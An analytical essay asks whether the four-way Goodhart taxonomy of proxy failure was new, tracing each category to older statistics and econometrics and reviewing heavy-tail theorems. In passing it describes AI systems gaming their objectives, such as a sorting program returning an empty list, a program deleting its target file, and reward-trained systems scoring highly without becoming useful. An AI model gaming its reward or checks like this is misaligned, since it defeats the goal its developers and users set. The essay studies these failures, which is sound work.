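# Was the Four-Way Goodhart Taxonomy New? Regressional, Extremal, Causal and Adversarial Proxy Failure and Their Antecedents

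## The four categories and what would count as new

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a paper on UK monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

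At the end of 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. A few months later, he and David Manheim, a researcher on metrics and public policy, expanded the argument into a ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The names of the four mechanisms, regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, are now common in writing on AI safety. It is less clear whether the ideas behind the names were new, since statisticians, econometricians, economists of incentives and evaluation researchers had been writing about failing measures for decades.

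### Proxies, goals and two ways of using them

Someone looking for dinner in an unfamiliar town has a goal, G, which is a good meal. She can't taste the food from the pavement, but she can see how full each restaurant is, and full restaurants tend to be good. How full a restaurant is serves as her proxy, or metric, M, which is something measurable that stands in for the goal.

A diner who knows that restaurants with good food tend to be full can walk down the street and pick the fullest one. This is selection, because she chooses among existing restaurants by their proxy value and changes none of them. The owner of a half-empty restaurant, who wants his food to be better, notices the same correlation and prints half-price vouchers. This is intervention, because he acts on the system to raise the proxy. His room fills up, but the cooking stays the same or gets worse because the kitchen is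 rushed. Good food draws crowds, so the correlation helps the diner choose, but it misleads the owner because a crowd does not improve the food.

A Goodhart effect is the weakening or collapse of the relation between M and G that comes from optimizing M, by either route.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant illustrates all four categories with height and basketball.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest category, occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. In Garrabrant's model the proxy is the goal plus noise, M = G + X, so a case with a very high M probably has both a high G and a high X, and its G will on average be lower than its M. For example, taller men tend to be better at basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The relation between height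 and skill was loose before any selection, and hard selection only exposes this. That makes the category an odd member of the group, since Goodhart's wording requires the relation to collapse.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. Garrabrant adds an abstract case that separates this effect from noise. Suppose the goal G and the proxy M follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with a positive correlation, but only points inside a large circle, G² + M² < r², are possible. We draw k points and keep the one with the highest M. At first, a larger k also yields a better G because the two are correlated. As k grows without limit, the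 chosen point approaches the edge of the circle where M = r and G = 0. Zero is the average value of G, so the chosen point ends up no better than a random draw. Without the circle, this reversal disappears and only the ordinary shortfall from noise remains.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. If G causes M, or some third factor causes both, then raising M by a route that bypasses G leaves G unchanged. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, sees that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of his other examples. The failure does not occur if the decision-maker only selects, so someone who wants to meet tall people can find them by going where the good players are.

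In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the use of the proxy. Suppose this agent wants W, which competes with G for the same resources. If he knows that high M is rewarded, he has an incentive to make high M coincide with high W, and doing so breaks the link between M and G. For example, aspiring professional players lie about their height.

| Category | What sets it off | Second agent needed? | Garrabrant's remedy |
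|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection on a noisy proxy | No | Choose the highest proxy value anyway, and expect less than it promises; look for a closer proxy |
| Extremal | Optimization strong enough to reach unfamiliar values | No | Stop short of the extreme, for instance by choosing at random among the better options |
| Causal | Intervention on the proxy | No | Select instead of intervening, or first check that the proxy causes the goal |
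| Adversarial | Another agent's knowledge of the proxy | Yes | Keep the proxy secret; little helps against a far more capable adversary |

The categories overlap. The first three describe how variables relate, while the adversarial one describes who is acting. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial models, a regulator ties an incentive to its metric, so the agent's new goal equals his old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then optimizes, which causes an extremal failure or a worse regressional one. The mechanism is the same as in those earlier categories, and the only difference is that the agent triggers it instead of the regulator.

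### What Garrabrant and Manheim claimed

Garrabrant posted his taxonomy on 30 December 2017. The paper followed on 13 March 2018, and its fourth and last version appeared on 24 February 2019. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy", so the four-way division is Garrabrant's, and much of the elaboration is presumably Manheim's.

Neither man claimed to have discovered the underlying effects. In the original post, Garrabrant connects each of the four types to something his readers could already have known. He lists three examples of the regressional type: regression to the mean (extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones), the winner's curse (the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the prize) and the optimizer's curse (the option that looks best in a decision analysis tends to turn out worse than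 estimated). He describes many cases of overfitting in machine learning as extremal. He says that people who object that correlation does not imply causation are mostly warning of the causal type, and he considers the adversarial type the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. If anything was new in 2017, it was the decision to distinguish these four types and present them together.

Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people understand proxy failures poorly, partly because the terminology is ambiguous and partly because discussions that rely on it ignore the distinctions among failures. They set out to specify more clearly how each mechanism occurs, and in their conclusion they call the result an attempt to categorize some "simple statistical misalignments". They also argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes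 the effects especially critical for artificial intelligence. However, Garrabrant wrote in the post that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal type.

Manheim later made a somewhat stronger claim. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), he credits the social scientist Donald Campbell, whose own law concerns the corruption of social indicators, with apparently finding the problem first, and Goodhart with finding it independently. He adds that the dynamics are more complex than either man discussed at the time, and cites the taxonomy for that added complexity. This is hard to dispute as a comparison with two short statements from the 1970s, but it leaves open how the taxonomy compares with everything else written by 2017.

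Manheim and Garrabrant meant to address that question. They warn that their categories do not match what earlier writers originally discussed under these names, and in a footnote they promise a separate, forthcoming paper on the relation to the earlier laws. No such paper seems to have appeared, at least not in the form they promised. The closest is *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, but it is probably not the paper they had in mind, because Manheim first drafted it in November 2018, three months before he and Garrabrant posted their last revision, which still contained the promise. Manheim's paper puts Campbell and Goodhart in order and calls Goodhart's observation a precursor of the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, but it does not sort the older laws into the four categories.

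The 2018 paper's bibliography has seven entries: Goodhart's 1975 paper, Garrabrant's post, an article by Jeffery Rodamar that compares Campbell's law with Goodhart's, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an essay by Gregory Lewis on why the highest scorers on one trait are rarely the highest on a correlated one, Campbell's paper on social indicators, and a popular German book by the economist Horst Siebert on perverse effects in economic policy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the Lucas critique but cite nothing by Lucas. Siebert's book is about incentives, but the bibliography includes none of the formal theory of incentives, the literature on causal inference, or the statistical work on selection.

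A thin bibliography is equally weak evidence that an idea was original and that its authors passed it off as original. But it does leave readers unable to tell from the paper which parts were old, so they have to compare it with work in the older fields.

### New concepts

A taxonomy can add something new in three ways. It can separate cases that earlier writers had lumped together, group known cases that nobody had treated as kinds of one thing, or support a conclusion that people couldn't have reached from the earlier results alone.

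The grouping could be new even if each of the four categories turns out to have a complete antecedent in some other field. It may also be that the grouping is old and only one distinction within it is sharper than before.

The inference test is the hardest to pass and the most informative. Statisticians already knew to mark down an estimate they had picked for being the highest, and econometricians already knew to ask what causes what before recommending a policy, so both of these remedies in the table can be stated without mentioning Goodhart. But someone facing a failed metric has to work out which problem she has before she can pick a remedy, and the remedies conflict. Under regressional Goodhart she should still choose the option with the highest score, while under extremal Goodhart that choice is the mistake. If the taxonomy contributed a new inference, it is most likely in this diagnosis.

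Novelty also depends on the audience. An idea that every econometrician learned in the 1980s may be new to a machine learning engineer in 2018, and whoever introduces it there deserves some credit for passing it on. For questions of priority, though, an idea is conceptually new only if no earlier work in any field contained it.

### New predictions

Philosophers of science have long argued about what it takes for a theory to predict something rather than merely fit it. Imre Lakatos sets the strictest well-known standard in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970). He accepts a new theory as an advance only if it has excess empirical content over its predecessor, meaning that it predicts novel facts the predecessor made improbable or ruled out, and only if some of that excess turns out to be true. Logical analysis can settle the first condition at once, but the second needs observation and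 may take an indefinite time.

One of his favourite cases was Einstein's prediction that the measured distance between two stars would differ between an ordinary night and a solar eclipse, which nobody had thought to check. He had no patience for the opposite kind of case, in which someone who already knows that swan A is white announces that all swans are white. That person makes no progress, because the claim leads only to the prediction that swan B is white too. Similarly, anyone who has seen ten metrics fail under pressure will expect an eleventh to fail without needing a taxonomy of Goodhart's law.

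According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a prediction counts as novel only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom already yields it. The taxonomy's rivals are the older theories in statistics and economics. An observation made after 2018 therefore gives the taxonomy no special credit if it follows equally well from a 1970s model of incentives.

A purely temporal standard has the awkward consequence that the support for a theory depends on when somebody learned a fact. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it did not belong to the problem that governed the construction of the hypothesis. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), was the drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the drift long before Einstein, but Zahar held that Einstein did not use it to build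 his theory. Michael Gardner later pointed out that the example fits a slightly different criterion, which he named use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

John Worrall developed this idea furthest. His standard example is the wave theory of light, which leaves the wavelength of each colour open. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes and calculate the wavelength from them. With that wavelength, the theory fits the fringes perfectly, but the fit doesn't support the claim that light is a wave, because the physicist used the fringes to set the wavelength. Worrall's test is whether the evidence was needed to construct the theory, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he denies that it matters at all which came first.

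John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that predicted results look impressive because a theory proposed in advance usually had independent reasons behind it. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions should not affect how well the evidence supports his theory. Worrall's version partly avoids Leplin's objection, because whether a theory needed a fact is a question of logic and doesn't depend on what the theorist hoped or intended.

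*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) draws on a list of AI failures collected by the researcher Victoria Krakovna. In one, a program that was supposed to sort a list returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, a program deleted the file that held the target output. Anyone can assign such cases to one of the four categories after reading about them, but that is accommodation. It would be prediction if someone could have used the taxonomy, but not the older theories, to work out beforehand which kind of failure would occur and under what conditions.

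A bare list of categories is hard to prove wrong. Garrabrant wrote of "(at least) four" mechanisms, so finding a fifth would not contradict him. The models within the categories can be tested, however. With the truncated normal distribution, for example, the true goal rises as selection gets stronger, peaks and then falls, and an experiment could fail to find that curve.

### Two names for one thing

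In 1927 the American psychologist and statistician Truman Kelley gave the name "jangle fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that two different words refer to two different things. His example was tests of intelligence and tests of school achievement, which he argued measured largely the same thing despite their separate names. The older term "jingle fallacy" refers to the opposite mistake of assuming that things are the same because they share a name.

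Writing on proxy failure is vulnerable to both. Garrabrant's complaint about "Goodhart's law" was in effect about jingle, since the one name covered several mechanisms. But the solution was to coin more names in a field that already had many. In *Multiparty Dynamics*, Manheim lists faulty reward functions, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, distributional shift, strategic behavior, reward hacking and "Proxyeconomics" among the terms for such failures, and says there are others. If "regressional Goodhart" means exactly the same thing as "regression to the mean under selection", the new term is only a synonym.

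A fair way to check whether a category is new is to replace its term with the older one and see whether any conclusion is lost. If none is, the new term is a relabeling. Lakatos had a similar contempt for theorists who meet a difficulty with what he called a linguistic reinterpretation, which reduces a theory's content, when a scientific explanation would have increased it.

The check can also come out in favour of the new term. Distributional shift means that a system meets conditions unlike those in which it learned, whatever the cause, such as a change in the weather. Garrabrant reserves extremal Goodhart for cases in which the optimization itself takes the proxy into unfamiliar conditions. Replacing "extremal Goodhart" with "distributional shift" would lose the conclusion that easing off the optimization would help.

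### Useful is not the same as new

A classification is useful if it helps people tell cases apart, remember what to check and talk to each other without confusion, and it can do all of this even if its contents were already known. For example, people identify birds with field guides that contain only species ornithologists had already described.

Other researchers soon began using the taxonomy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes the four categories in a paragraph of background before turning to its main subject, case studies of metrics that did harm. This use suggests that the taxonomy is a convenient summary of how proxies fail, but it has no bearing on whether the taxonomy was the first, because people cite the formulation they can use, which may not be the earliest.

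Manheim's later work shows how much the choice of categories depends on their purpose. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim 2023), written for people who have to design metrics, sets the mathematical dynamics aside and lists four "high-level causes": the difficulty of finding suitable data, imperfect correlation, the misuse of correlations in ways that can create perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. The third cause combines rash extrapolation to extreme cases with badly aimed incentives, which the 2018 taxonomy separates. The fourth has no counterpart in that taxonomy, because a formula like M = G + X assumes a definite goal G, which a committee whose members want different things does not have.

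## Regressional Goodhart and the statistics of selection

Suppose an examiner marks a large class, and each student's mark, M, is the sum of what she knows, G, and her luck on the day, X, so M = G + X. For simplicity, assume that knowledge and luck are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of a student's mark. If a student scores 2, the best guess about her knowledge is therefore 1.

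If the variances differ, so does the split. For normal variables, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Luck is independent of G, so the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(X). The expected goal for a case with proxy value m is therefore:

E[G | M = m] = mean of G + (m − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

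If luck has three times the variance of knowledge, a score of 2 predicts knowledge of only 0.5. A higher score still always predicts a better student, and each extra point predicts the same increase in knowledge at the top of the class as in the middle.

Manheim and Garrabrant use this model too, but they give no formula for the shortfall. Other people had supplied one long before.

### A formula with many discoverers

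Psychometricians, who study mental tests, treat a test score as a true score plus error. They define a test's reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, which is the ratio in the equation above. In the 1920s Truman Kelley recommended estimating a person's true score by multiplying the observed score by the reliability, then adding the group average multiplied by one minus the reliability. This is the same equation with its terms rearranged. With a group average of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, a score of 130 becomes an estimate of 124. The name "regressional Goodhart" is a little awkward because Kelley, whose formula underlies it, also warned against assuming that two names must refer to two different things.

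The word "regression" is older still. In 1886 Francis Galton compared the heights of parents and their grown children, and found that the children of very tall parents were also tall but deviated from the average by only about two-thirds as much. Galton was studying inheritance, and his data didn't involve anyone making a choice. Regression becomes a problem when someone picks a case because of its high score and takes that score at face value.

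The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described such a case in 1971. Oil companies that bid for a drilling lease each estimate how much oil lies under the tract. The estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest one tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated, a problem known as the winner's curse. K. C. Brown made a related point about companies' investment projects in 1974, and J. Richard Harrison and James March generalized it to decisions in organizations in 1984. A manager who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if her estimates are unbiased.

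Richard Michaud applied the idea to finance in 1989. A portfolio optimizer is a program that computes the best mix of assets from estimates of their returns and risks. It favours assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, which are the assets whose estimates are most likely to be too favourable. Michaud called such programs "estimation-error maximizers". This is probably the older statement closest to Garrabrant's, since it describes an optimizer that selects for the error in its proxy.

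Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the general effect its best-known name before 2017. They showed that selection alone causes the disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased, and that the disappointment can be substantial. They complained that decision analysts and management scientists did not understand the problem well. Their bibliography includes earlier work by the oil engineers, Brown, and Harrison and March.

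Their simplest example, which the EA Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so she expects a gain of 0.85 and gets nothing. With ten such options the highest estimate would average about 1.54, and with a hundred about 2.5. Kelley's formula corrects this error. The true values don't vary, so Var(G) and the ratio are both zero, and the best estimate for every option is the common average of zero.

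People keep finding this result independently. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalled that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had published a version in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler and without any contact with them. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" is about a tree with many branches, on each of which someone estimates the payoffs of two options and takes the one that looks better. The average of those winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. Smith and Winkler had studied a single choice among many options, but both groups used hierarchical Bayesian methods to correct the bias. The 2007 paper collected three citations in almost twenty years.

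A commenter on his post remembered a similar argument, about companies bidding for a contract, from *The World of Mathematics*, a series published in 1956. If the commenter's memory is right, the winner's curse was in print fifteen years before the oil engineers described it.

Harrison and Max Bazerman treated several of these effects as related before Garrabrant did, in their 1995 chapter "Regression to the mean, expectation inflation, and the winner's curse in organizational contexts", which is cited in *The Loser's Curse*, a paper on the American football draft. AI researchers had also had the chance to learn about the optimizer's curse. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) explained Smith and Winkler's result on LessWrong, where Garrabrant would post his taxonomy six years later. Muehlhauser took a quotation and an illustration from the 2009 edition of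 Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook.

### The objection that nothing collapses

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a 2019 post, argues that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law, because Goodhart's wording requires a collapse. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, and none of the other three mechanisms is at work, then height was a mediocre guide to skill before scouts used it and is no worse a guide among seven-footers. The post adds that if the category means only that people can't perfectly optimize what they can't perfectly measure, everyone already knew it.

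The critic considered two ways to redefine Goodhart's law. The first would widen it to cover any failure to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy. The second, which the critic preferred, would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. The second definition excludes the regressional type, although the critic would have kept one form of it, the claim that strongly correlated variables leave more of this error than people naively expect.

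Manheim replied that his existing work either admitted the critic's points or addressed them, but he did not take up the argument directly. He pointed to the 2018 paper, which connects the category more clearly to Gregory Lewis's essay on diverging tails; a later paper on cases with several agents; and an unfinished series of posts that might clarify the difference between the regressional and extremal types.

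The 2018 paper arguably strengthens the objection. Manheim and Garrabrant write that, in the regressional type, cases above a high threshold on M can still be expected to have a higher G than others. Their own definition of a Goodhart effect requires a collapse, but the proxy still seems to work here.

Whether anything collapses depends on the statistic. In the examiner's class, the slope of the prediction line never changes, and the gap between M and the expected G grows in proportion to M throughout. But the correlation between M and G falls from 0.71 across the whole class to about 0.30 among the top 1% of marks. The top students all have similar marks, so marks explain little of the difference between them, while luck varies as much relative to knowledge as it did before.

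The critic mentioned this fall in correlation in passing and doubted that Garrabrant had it in mind. Psychometricians call it restriction of range, and Karl Pearson published formulas for it in 1903 in a paper on natural selection. A university that looks only at its own students may find that entrance scores barely predict grades and wrongly conclude that the entrance test is useless. But the fall in correlation gives the university no reason to admit applicants with lower scores, so the objection seems right as long as the noise is normal.

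### Unavoidable in one sense only

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the effects because "it cannot be avoided". They argue that any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail.

This conflates missing the best option with being disappointed by the chosen one. Someone who chooses with imperfect information will sometimes miss the best option, and no statistical method can prevent that. But Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", that prevent disappointment on average. In the simple case of normal distributions, the adjustment is Kelley's formula. Measuring the chosen option again also works, provided that the new measurement's error is independent of the first measurement's error, which is why machine learning researchers set aside test data.

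The stronger claim, that every inexact metric overstates the goal at the top, is false. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. For normal variables with means of zero, where the goal varies more than the error, they prove that the expected goal among cases above a very high threshold m approaches

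m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If c is zero, the fraction is a / (a + b), which is Kelley's ratio. If c equals −b, the fraction is exactly 1, and the shortfall disappears even though the metric is inexact. Kelley's adjusted scores have errors of just this kind, since they tend to be too low for the best students and too high for the worst. If c is even more negative, the goal exceeds the proxy. For example, with a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, the fraction is 1.25.

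The adjustment can also change which option is best. Suppose two job applicants come from a pool in which ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One scores 2 on a short test whose noise has a variance of 3, so her expected ability is 0.5. The other scores 1 on a long test whose noise has a variance of one-third, so her expected ability is 0.75. The employer should hire the applicant with the lower score. Garrabrant's advice under regressional Goodhart, to choose the option with the highest proxy value anyway, is therefore safe only if the proxy is equally reliable for every option. Smith and Winkler cover the general case because they let the uncertainty differ between options.

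Manheim soon narrowed the claim in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), writing that the phenomenon is unavoidable in "unconstrained optimization using a fixed metric" but that the resulting mistakes should be avoidable. He suggested limiting how hard an AI system optimizes, or using a metric that people can correct as they go along. He did not think most of the issues he raised were new, and said his first four conclusions, including the one against unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric, restated well-understood claims in AI safety.

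The suggestion to limit optimization conflicts with Garrabrant's advice. In the examiner's class, each extra point of M adds half a point of expected G, so stopping early gives up expected G. Manheim's caution makes sense for regressional Goodhart only if the proxy differs from the goal by something other than well-behaved normal noise.

### Benign when the errors have thin tails

Garrabrant considered the regressional type by far the most benign of the four. How benign it is depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution, especially its tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

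Normal distributions have very thin tails. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. An extremely high M is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high G with a fairly high X, because a huge value of either one alone would be much rarer. In heavy-tailed distributions, such as the distribution of wealth, huge values are much less rare, so a very large sum most likely has one huge part and one ordinary part. If the error has the heavier tail, the huge part will be the error.

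A foundation might rank charities by estimated benefit per dollar. Most of the estimates are slightly off, but occasionally an analyst misplaces a decimal point by one or more places. If the list is long enough, the charities at the top will be those whose estimates were inflated by these typos, and they will be no better than the average charity.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked this out for what they called the regressional case, where the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal approaches its average over all cases as the threshold on M rises, so selection eventually gains nothing. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit.

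Thomas and Kwa gave the proofs in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The second result generalizes one for bounded or normal errors that Leo Gao and colleagues proved in 2022, in an appendix to a paper on reward models. Thomas and Kwa had not seen their results elsewhere, but they noted that a textbook on heavy-tailed distributions contained many similar ones. They also proved that if the error is independent, selection can never do worse than a random draw.

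In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended the analysis to AI systems that learn from human ratings. Developers usually penalize such a system for straying too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from mistakes in the ratings. The paper found that if those mistakes are heavy-tailed, the system can still earn a very high reward without becoming more useful.

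El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give the most systematic treatment in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep only the top fraction of cases ranked by M and study how the correlation between M and G among those cases changes as the fraction shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing is merely useless, with a correlation near zero, and strong if it does harm, with a negative correlation.

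With a normal goal and normal error, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. When the goal is instead evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation of the error is only 1/256 of the goal's, M and G are almost perfectly correlated across all cases. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average goal rises to about 0.99 and stays there however strong the selection. If it follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average goal rises at first and then falls back towards 0.5, the value of a random draw. The errors in these two examples have the same variance, so the overall correlation can't be used to tell the good proxy from the bad one.

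The correlation turns negative because, when the error follows a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the minimum error needed to pass. To pass a threshold of 10, a case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error's density falls as the fifth power of its size, the error exceeds that minimum by a third on average, so the better case ends up with an average M of 13.0 and the worse one with 13.3. Among the cases that pass, a higher score is therefore slight evidence of a lower goal.

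If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the effect of selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between M and the goal approaches 1 as selection tightens, so M becomes a better measure the harder people target it, contrary to Goodhart's law. The correlation turns negative if the error has the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. With a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least about half the candidates, and with 0.99, at least 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits assume a bad error distribution and are unnecessary when errors are normal. Even in one of the simulations with two power laws, the reversal appeared only when selection reached roughly one case in four million, far beyond the recommended limit of about one in 256.

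El-Mhamdi and Hoang believed they were the first to prove a direct link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error, but Thomas and Kwa had posted closely related theorems seventeen months earlier. This looks like another independent rediscovery. El-Mhamdi and Hoang may have had their results for some time, since according to a footnote, their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google because it mentioned YouTube.

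All of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often implausible. Thomas and Kwa admit that ambitious plans probably have both more variable consequences and less reliable evaluations. When the error depends on the goal, selection can do worse than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens. The error in their case has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come mostly from terrible cases.

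Majka and El-Mhamdi show that a dependent error can reverse the rule about tails. In their example, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is close to zero. As selection gets harder, the expected goal falls toward zero, its minimum, and it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. At high thresholds, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if the tail exponent is 3, and to about a sixteenth if it is 5.

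| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection tightens | Does stopping early help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | No |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | No, but going on gains nothing |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | Yes |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising | No |
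| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Yes |

Papers already use these terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang class the third case in the table as strong Goodhart because over-optimizing loses value. Majka and El-Mhamdi class it as weak because they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. They call the first case "benign" because the correlation vanishes while the goal keeps growing. Garrabrant's use of "benign" was accurate for that case, but he applied it to the whole category.

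These results also weaken the objection that nothing collapses. The critic assumed that a higher proxy value always predicts a higher goal value, but independent noise does not guarantee that. If the noise has a heavy enough tail, the relation between M and G breaks down at the highest values of M, as Goodhart described, even with no adversary and no change in the process that generates the cases. Garrabrant and his critic both had roughly normal noise in mind and generalized from it.

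### What the label added

By the standard of conceptual novelty, "regressional Goodhart" is a relabeling, because replacing it with "regression to the mean under selection" loses no conclusion. Kelley already advised expecting less than the proxy indicates and gave the exact amount, and Smith and Winkler gave the same advice. Their work also implies that one should look for a closer proxy, since a more reliable measure needs less correction. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that the effect is "also known as" the coming apart of tails.

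The 2017 category may be slightly worse than the older versions. A reader would learn from Smith and Winkler how to correct her estimates, and that the option with the highest score may not be the best one after the correction. If she knew only the 2017 category, she would think that the effect is mild and unavoidable and that she should take the highest score regardless. All three claims need qualification.

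The label did help start some research. In a comment on their 2023 post, Thomas and Kwa explained that they had assumed an independent error because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart. Previous work had formalized the extremal argument, and they thought it more interesting to show that a proxy can fail even when its error is unrelated to the goal. Garrabrant had separated pure noise from the other ways a proxy can fail, which gave them a well-defined problem, although their answer undercut his claim that the category is benign. The label was not necessary for such results, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached much the same theorems starting from Strathern's one-sentence version of the law, and mention the taxonomy only as an earlier attempt to distinguish root causes.

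## Extremal Goodhart and the limits of extrapolation

A farmer wants to buy land that will grow a lot of wheat. She can't test the yield before she buys, so she uses annual rainfall as her proxy. Her records come from dry districts with 100 to 300 millimetres of rain, where every extra 100 millimetres is associated with about one more tonne per hectare. Suppose the true yield is r − r³/400, with r in hundreds of millimetres. Within her records the second term never reaches 0.07 tonnes, so a straight line fits almost perfectly. She buys the wettest land on the market, which gets 2,000 millimetres. The line predicts 20 tonnes per hectare, but the land is a swamp and the true yield is zero. Land with about 1,150 millimetres would have given her 7.7 tonnes per hectare.

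The formula contains no noise, so this failure is not due to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call it model insufficiency, one of their two subtypes of extremal Goodhart. The relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the decision-maker has simplified it, either because she had too few observations or because she preferred a simple measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G + G′, where G′ is the error from the simplification. For the farmer, G′ is r³/400, which is very small in the dry districts and very large in the swamp.

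The other subtype is a change in regime, where someone can learn the relation exactly in the ordinary range and still be wrong beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples about wind. In the first, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so its highest readings no longer correspond to damage in the usual way. In the second, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the surface slows the air. Someone who chose the height for an airborne turbine by extending the lower relation upwards would run into this problem. The first example is a fault in measurement, while the second is a difference in the process being measured.

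Their formula for a regime change is G = M + x up to some threshold a, and G = M + y above it. If x and y are constants, this is an odd model of a collapse, because optimizing harder would undo the loss. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −5, the goal drops from 10 to 6 as the proxy goes from 10 to 11. The goal then climbs at the old rate, and when the proxy reaches 16 the goal is 11, higher than before the break.

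More data from the observed range can expose the problem in only one of the two subtypes. Precise enough measurements in the dry districts would reveal the farmer's missing term, but no amount of data from below a threshold can show what happens above it.

### The circle in numbers

Garrabrant's example of a joint normal distribution inside a circle shows the reversal most clearly. Let the goal G and the proxy M each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8, and allow only points within 4 units of the centre. Without the circle, the expected goal is 0.8 times the proxy, by the formula Kelley used for test scores. With the circle, a point with proxy value m can't have a goal above √(16 − m²), so the better outcomes are cut off as m grows.

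| Proxy value | Expected goal without the circle | Highest goal the circle allows | Expected goal with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.46 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.65 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.94 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

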